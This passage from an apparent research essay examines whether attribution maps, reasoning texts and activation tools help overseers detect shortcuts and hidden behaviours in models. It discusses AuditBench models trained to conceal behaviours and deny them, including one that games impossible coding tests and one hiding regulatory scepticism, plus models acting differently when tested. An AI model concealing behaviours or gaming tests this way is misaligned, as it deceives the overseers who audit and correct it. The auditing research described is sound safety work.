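Their title claims that some explanations may be effective for detecting "unknown" shortcuts, but the program had learned from 70 models with the same shortcut. An overseer who could train those models would already know what to look for. The program may also have recognised something other than the shortcut. On images that lacked the stripe and came from unconnected classes, its accuracy with the ideal maps was 49%, because a correct map has no shortcut to show on such images. Real maps did better, so they must have contained some side effect of training on altered data. A detector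 based on side effects could still be useful if it recognised shortcuts that were not in its training data, but the overseer would learn only that something was wrong and would have to find the feature herself.

### Inspecting the right inputs

If a feature occurs in a share *p* of the inputs and an overseer inspects *n* of them at random, the probability that she never meets it is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a feature appears in 1% of reviews, an overseer who reads a random sample of 50 has a 61% chance of missing it. She would need to read 299 reviews to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and even then she could easily overlook a single odd highlight. Software can score far more reviews than she can read, then list the tokens that most often rank near the top. The list would include ratings, provided the attribution method finds them.

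An overseer can also search for candidates directly. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a system in which a language model reads batches of training texts, without their labels, and proposes patterns that recur but shouldn't matter for the task. It writes each pattern as a rule that a program can check, such as whether a review contains a number followed by "/10". The overseer can then find every text that fits the rule, even if the pattern is rare. She doesn't have to think of the patterns herself, but the language model may also miss some.

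For language models, the inputs that matter may not be in any dataset the overseer has. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours and not admit to them, then had an AI agent try to identify each one. One behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. An agent that could only chat with the model rarely discovered this, presumably because it had no reason to claim to work there.

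A tool that made the model write likely user messages solved the problem. Some of these imaginary users said they were from Anthropic, so the agent tested how the model treated people from different companies. It identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The tool helped only by supplying inputs that the agent would not have thought of, not by explaining any output.

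### Seeing the feature and dismissing it

Some of the clearest evidence that people overlook a visible shortcut comes from medicine. In a randomised trial by Jabbour et al. (2023), 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants used case descriptions and chest X-rays to diagnose patients who had respiratory failure. All the clinicians also saw a model's predictions, and half saw heatmaps of the areas the model had used.

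Some of the models were deliberately biased. One gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, and its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, from a baseline of about 73%, and that the heatmaps did not help them regain it. A reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 4.4 points with heatmaps and 2.9 without.

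These clinicians had the expertise to know that pneumonia doesn't show in the collarbones. But their task was to diagnose a patient, and they may have paid little attention to the heatmap. An auditor of the model who saw bones highlighted in one patient after another might well do better.

With text, readers may also have trouble working out why a word is highlighted. Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, trained a simple classifier to detect fake reviews of Chicago hotels. "Chicago" was one of the words it associated most strongly with fakes. Eight participants looked at reviews with such words highlighted, and all were confused. They tried to guess why the words mattered, and when that failed, they ignored the highlights or settled on reasons that had nothing to do with the model.

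Qu and colleagues then had language models propose explanations for the highlighted words, for instance that writers of fake reviews tend to use prominent place and brand names. When participants saw these explanations beside the highlights, they began to think about patterns in the writing. In a separate study with 220 people, those who had received such explanations became better at spotting fake reviews without help than those who had seen only the highlighted words.

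However, these explanations describe the reviews and may misdescribe the classifier. City names also predict fake reviews in Houston, New York and Los Angeles. An overseer who read the note about place names might expect the classifier to treat "Houston" as an equally strong sign of a fake review. It probably doesn't, because it scores individual words and learned those scores from reviews of Chicago hotels. Qu and colleagues acknowledge they can't guarantee the explanations are faithful to the model. Seven of the eight participants also accepted explanations that matched their own ideas about fake reviews and rejected others, which is a poor way to learn about a model that works differently.

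In an earlier paper, *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (2024), Qu, Arguello and Wang found that people understood odd features better when they could see the surrounding phrases (such as "no problems") and how often the word occurred with each label. But the researchers had picked out the odd words for them, and left it to future work to find out how to get users to notice such words unprompted.

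Highlights can also make people trust a model too much. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making with Explanations* (2023) found that feature-based explanations did not improve people's decisions and increased their overreliance on the model. Explanations that showed similar examples worked better.

### Reading the reasoning of language models

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an overseer may prefer to read that instead of coloured tokens. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in such a text influenced later ones. They used reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 on simple maths problems. They deleted one earlier sentence at a time, had the model write the next sentence again, and counted the deleted sentence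 as an influence if the meaning of the rewritten sentence changed.

Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions, which asked them to pick the one of four earlier sentences that had influenced a target sentence. They chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even when at least half of them agreed on an answer, it was right only about 40% of the time.

In one problem, a man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The earlier sentence that counts as important to it is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," although a reader would more naturally pick the one that states the distance. Without that remark, the model instead wrote what it should find first.

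As in other deletion tests, duplication matters here, because the distance also appears in the original question. The filler sentence may have determined what the model wrote about next, while the distance came from elsewhere. So the participants may have been right about where the number came from. But they were asked which deletion would change the sentence, and had even seen what it would change to. An overseer who relied on the same intuition to find the cause of a harmful output could easily choose the wrong sentence.

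Explanations that people like may be the least useful for catching errors. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that participants rated reasoning texts least helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, with 56.5% of responses calling them helpful. They gave the highest ratings to explanations produced independently of the model's reasoning. The more an explanation convinced people that an answer was correct, the worse they became at detecting wrong answers.

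A display of a model's internal state doesn't necessarily help either. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), people designed their own chatbots, some using such a display. Afterwards, they rated their own ability to predict unintended behaviour, and the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.53). Self-ratings are weak evidence, since people may predict better or worse than they think.

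### When the overseer is an AI agent

Sheshadri and colleagues found that AI agents also overlook evidence, even though they can read far more output than people can. Their agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. With chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of the runs. None of the additional tools scored input tokens, so the experiment concerns how an overseer uses evidence in general.

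One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder found internal features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a strong clue. The agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code, and never checked for this kind of cheating. Another model became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries of test conversations described this directly, but the agent interpreted it as flattery.

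The agent also followed false leads. One tool altered a model's internal activity to make it more honest, but the altered models often produced false confessions of faults. The agent's success rate fell to 22.3% with this tool. False alarms from an attribution method could cause similar problems, because an overseer who investigates every highlighted hospital tag has less time to investigate the model that really uses one.

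Clues sometimes helped the agent find the hidden behaviour. When a model was hiding scepticism about AI regulation, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed towards regulation and criticism of government. Agents more capable than Haiku 4.5, which is well behind the best models of late 2026, may make better use of such clues. The agent also never used a text-completion tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When Sheshadri and colleagues had a second model write varied inputs for the tool and return all the results, the success rate rose from about 35% to 58%.

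## Testing explanations of language models by editing the prompt

An overseer can test an explanation of a model's output by using it to predict what the model will do when the input changes. If the film-review classifier relies on the rating, changing "3/10" to "9/10" should make its label positive, while deleting "dull" should change very little. She can then make both edits and check her predictions. The model's behaviour on the edited text is the ground truth, so she doesn't need a list of the tokens that mattered.

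Researchers call this standard counterfactual simulatability. An explanation meets it if it helps someone predict the results of counterfactual edits. A benchmark can measure the help by comparing predictions made with and without the explanation:

uplift = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

The film-review classifier mostly uses the rating, so someone shown a highlight on "3/10" would probably predict the results of both edits correctly, while someone shown a highlight on "dull" would probably get both wrong. The evaluator can also choose edits that keep the review normal, which avoids the unnatural inputs that deletion tests create.

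Explanations that people find plausible can fail this test. In an example from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 was asked whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It answered yes and explained that people in Morocco, a mostly Muslim country, don't often eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to get there too, but when asked, GPT-4 answered no. On tasks with two possible answers, predictions of what GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 would answer, based on their explanations, were right only about 80% of the time. The accuracy of these predictions did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations.

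### Finding the cause of an odd mistake

Tests of this kind need behaviours to explain and edits to try, and researchers have usually had to think of both. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated the work with a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). It has four steps:

1. The model under study answers thousands of prompts, 30 times each. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
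2. A Claude model reads the responses and flags behaviour that seems unexpected. It also writes a yes/no question that detects the behaviour in a single response.
3. An AI agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways. After each edit, it collects a new batch of responses, and another model uses the yes/no question to count how many show the behaviour.
4. A judge model scores how well these experiments support the agent's explanation.

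One prompt asked Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, to explain an animation script. The script contained a function, `randomNum(max, min)`, that multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by `max`, rounds the result down and adds `min`. For `randomNum(10, 2)`, the first two steps give a whole number from 0 to 9, so the final result is between 2 and 11. Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9, and 26 of its 30 responses misstated the range.

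The agent then renamed the parameters `a` and `b`. The program does exactly the same thing with the new names, but Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses. Other edits narrowed down the cause:

| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the mistake |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what the parameters do | 73% |
| Rename both parameters, to "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
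| Rename both parameters, to "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Rename only "max", to "a" | 17% |
| Rename only "min", to "offset" | 7% |
| Rename both parameters, to "a" and "b" | 3% |

Gemma apparently treated the parameter names as the limits of the output, mostly when both names suggested limits. Few people would have marked the names as the cause, because someone looking for evidence about the range would mark the line that calculates it. That line also contains `max` and `min`, so highlighting them wouldn't show whether the model was following the arithmetic or responding to the ordinary meaning of the words. Renaming the parameters separates these possibilities because it changes the words but not the arithmetic.

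Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out the rest. The wide gap helps to prevent mislabelling by chance. If a behaviour occurs half the time, the difference between two batches of 30 responses to the same prompt has a standard deviation of about 13 points, so a 50-point change is very unlikely to occur by chance. The false claims are not easy to spot, because they involve edits that the agent had thought worth trying.

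### Three tools that did not help

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test three tools that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of the activation at a chosen token. A sparse autoencoder lists the internal features active at that token.

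A predictor agent received the original prompt, the response, and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It could also use one of the tools up to five times. The table gives results on 1,294 claims about Gemma, with three different models as the predictor. Each number is the probability that the predictor rates a random true claim above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance.

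| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and response only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved the predictions, and two made Gemini's clearly worse. Karvonen and colleagues got the same result with a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and again when they allowed more tool calls.

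The outputs usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. The natural-language autoencoder's outputs stated that one caused the other for only three of 479 true claims. The predictor had to guess the connection and was sometimes wrong. In one example, Gemma had to look up a streaming channel and chose "xqc", the name of a famous streamer, which it had copied from the default settings of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

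This result doesn't directly test token attribution. Attribution scores are meant to capture the kind of connection these descriptions lacked. Karvonen and colleagues barred tools that alter the prompt or the activations, because such a tool could simply run the experiment. This rule excludes occlusion and LIME but seems to allow gradient methods, which they didn't try.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) did test attribution, but with a different kind of edit. Three open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. A perturbation method found the most influential part of each passage, which the researchers put into a sentence such as "The most important tokens for the model's prediction are…". GPT-5-mini then predicted how the model would answer another question about the same passage. Highlighted tokens changed GPT-5-mini's accuracy by between −1.1 and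 0.6 points, while highlighted sentences raised it by 10 to 17 points. The model's own step-by-step reasoning raised it by 18 to 24 points.

The poor result for tokens may have little to do with faithfulness. A highlight can correctly show which word led to one answer without revealing anything about the answer to a different question. The gains from reasoning also come largely from information about the passage. When GPT-5-mini read reasoning by Llama, its predictions improved by 24 points for Llama and by an average of 18 points for the other models. A more direct test would give CHIVE's predictor a gradient map of each prompt and ask it the same questions about edits.

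### Behaviours that researchers trained into models

Karvonen and colleagues chose their three tools because earlier work had used them successfully to audit models with implanted behaviours. They cite AuditBench, a collection of 56 models by Sheshadri and colleagues, as an example. An investigator using AuditBench has to discover a hidden behaviour, whereas CHIVE's predictor is given the behaviour and has to judge one possible cause.

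AuditBench covers 14 behaviours, each trained into four versions of a model. Two versions learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and two from documents that described it. In each pair, one model learned to hide the behaviour by imitating responses that didn't reveal it, while the other received training that also penalised confessions.

These choices strongly affected how often the investigating agent succeeded. Across all the tools, it identified the behaviour in 51.3% of runs when the model had learned from documents and only imitated discreet responses, but in 22.2% when the model had learned from conversations and the training also penalised confessions. The three best tools overall use a second model to write varied inputs. With these, the agent succeeded in 52% to 58% of runs, well above chat alone. With the best of them, the agent succeeded in more than 80%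 of runs on both kinds of document-trained model. On the hardest models, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve did worse than chat.

Tools that read or altered activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models. They made little difference on models that had learned from conversations and imitated discreet responses, and lowered the rate by about 4 points on both kinds of model trained with penalties. Activation oracles were among the more effective tools, but sparse autoencoders helped little overall. AuditBench is therefore only weak evidence that these tools work well on implanted behaviours. It also does not test token attribution, because none of its tools scores input tokens.

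Karvonen and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the cases where the tools succeed. Narrow training can leave concepts in a model's activations that have nothing to do with the prompt. For instance, if a model has learned to keep a particular word secret, an investigator can look for a concept that is active at the start of the reply but appears nowhere in the conversation. In the `randomNum` case, by contrast, the parameter names, the arithmetic and the range all come from the prompt or the answer. A tool that mentions all of them doesn't show which one caused the mistake.

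The difference between the tasks may matter as much as the difference between the behaviours. A tool that mentions an unexpected topic can help an investigator who doesn't know what to look for, even if it can't show cause and effect. CHIVE's evaluation doesn't score this kind of help, although an overseer looking for unexpected features needs it.

Karvonen and colleagues doubt that overseers need much help thinking of possible causes for a model's behaviour. They took four odd behaviours that other researchers had explained with a natural-language autoencoder, described only the behaviours to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, and asked for five possible causes. For every behaviour, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. However, the test covers only four cases, and Karvonen and colleagues knew the published causes when they wrote the descriptions.

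### From planted hints to general questions

Before CHIVE, researchers mostly used hints, like those Alon and colleagues added to exam questions, to test predictions about edits. Hints give a clear ground truth, but only for a feature the researchers planted and an effect they expected.

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained models to write reasoning that would let another model predict such changes. With gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the score rose by 35 points on hint tests but by only 2 points on more general edits, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most. Karvonen and colleagues cite this gap as evidence that strong results on hint tests may overstate how well a method works in general.

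The two numbers are on different scales, though. For general edits, Hase and Potts report ordinary accuracy. For hints, they use

G-mean = √(*a* × *b*)

where *a* is the share of hint-influenced answers that the predictor catches, and *b* is the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly clears. In one set of tests, hints changed 35% of the model's answers. A predictor that never suspected a hint would have been right 65% of the time, but its G-mean would have been 0. Gains can therefore look much larger on this scale.

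Other results from Hase and Potts show more clearly how narrow the improvement was. Training on hints did not improve predictions about general edits, nor did training on general edits improve predictions about hints. In another experiment, training raised the G-mean from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one.

Training on CHIVE's more varied experiments generalised better. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to predict whether edits would change its own behaviour, then tested it on hints, which the training had not included. In one test, users described a dispute and added their own opinion of who was at fault. Before this training, the model always predicted that removing the opinion would change its verdict. Afterwards, it predicted a change in 82% of the cases where the verdict did change and 9% of those where it didn't. In a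 related experiment, a different model trained on the same data predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well, so the improvement doesn't mean that Qwen had learned to observe its own reasoning.

The trained models' written explanations were less useful. They helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. An explanation's benchmark score therefore depends partly on which predictor uses it.

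### Who decides what to edit

CHIVE's labels record what the model did, whereas a language model proposed A3Bench's labels. But people and other models still decide what CHIVE measures. Karvonen and colleagues revised the instructions for flagging behaviour many times after reading the results, and supplied 185 examples to guide the flagging. The investigating agent then chose which edits to try.

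They also removed many claims before the main evaluation. A judge model rated each proposed cause from 1 (a vague statistical association) to 4 (a concrete mechanism), and they dropped claims rated below 3. They wanted to exclude effects such as a story's heroine changing from Sarah to Anna after a trivial edit. But many shortcuts are also statistical associations with no obvious mechanism, like the word "Chicago" in fake hotel reviews, so this filter may remove some of the features that an overseer would least expect.

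The main result holds without these filters, as the tools also gave no uplift on the full set of 4,433 claims about Gemma. The vague effects were not random either. On claims about Qwen3-8B with low ratings, the version of Qwen that had learned from experiments scored 0.848, compared with 0.822 for Opus 4.8, which had only the prompt and response. But even the unfiltered claims come from investigations that the final judge scored at least 8 out of 10, so behaviours that the agent couldn't explain are probably under-represented.

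Editing the prompt can also miss a cause that nobody thinks to edit. Qwen3-8B was asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time and cited the show's popularity in its reasoning. When the agent moved the show from the top of the list to the end, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. An agent that hadn't tried this might have accepted the model's explanation. A token highlight wouldn't have helped much, since it could mark the show's name but not its position in the list.

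Even an agent with good ideas can't find some causes. As in deletion tests, a second copy of a cue can hide the effect of changing the first. CHIVE also skips behaviours that occur in fewer than 30% of responses. Karvonen and colleagues point to a harder case, in which a model behaves differently because it suspects it is being tested but never mentions the suspicion. There may be no edit that removes the suspicion without changing anything else.

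CHIVE would probably miss the film-review classifier. Its label for "Great cast, dull plot, 3/10" is correct, so nothing about the output looks odd enough to flag. Users can change what CHIVE's first model looks for, but they would have to decide to investigate correct answers too.

### Token attribution on real failures

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, applied token attribution to mistakes that models made on ordinary benchmarks, including maths, coding and following instructions. They asked why a model had preferred a wrong token to a better one. Models give each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. The quantity to explain is

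Δℓ = ℓ(wrong token) − ℓ(better token)

A logit difference of 1 makes the wrong token about 2.7 times as likely as the better one. Tan and colleagues used AttnLRP, which passes this difference back through the model's layers and divides it among the input tokens. Tokens with positive scores pushed the model towards the mistake, and those with negative scores pushed it away.

In one case, a user asked for a travel plan for Japan in Shakespearean style, without commas. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, began "In the land of thy golden halls" and then wrote a comma, where "and" would have been better. The word "commas" in the instructions did not count against the comma in this model, but it clearly did in a version with 4 billion parameters. The highlight suggests that the small model failed to apply the instruction.

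This method could be used on only 17% to 41% of failures, depending on the benchmark, mainly because Tan and colleagues often couldn't find a single token that would have led the model to a correct answer. They examined 57 usable failures from three of the benchmarks in detail, and in 23 of them the token scores were no help in finding the cause. The scores were least helpful in maths, where a mistake may come from a faulty calculation inside the model rather than misplaced attention to the prompt.

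Even the other 34 cases depend on human judgement, because people decided which tokens were relevant. Tan and colleagues counted a failure as explained if the scores showed the model giving too little weight to relevant tokens or too much to irrelevant ones. The two annotators agreed on only 47% to 71% of cases before they discussed how to apply the categories, and on 88% in a further round on coding failures afterwards. The categories also have no obvious place for a mistake like Gemma's, in which the model used relevant tokens in the wrong way.

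In a separate experiment that relied less on judgement, Tan and colleagues took 60 failures and masked the highest-scoring tokens one after another until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. This took an average of 1.7 masked tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with a related method, and 3.7 with plain gradients. This is fairly good evidence that the first two methods find tokens that influence the mistake. However, Tan and colleagues don't report how many tokens they would have had to mask at random, and a model that no longer prefers one wrong token may choose another.

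Tan and colleagues also criticise gradients for highlighting "Japan" and "Shakespearean" in the travel example instead of the instruction about commas. This assumes that the instruction should be highlighted, but the request for Shakespearean style may well have made the model more likely to write a comma. They could check by asking for the same plan in plain modern English and counting the commas.
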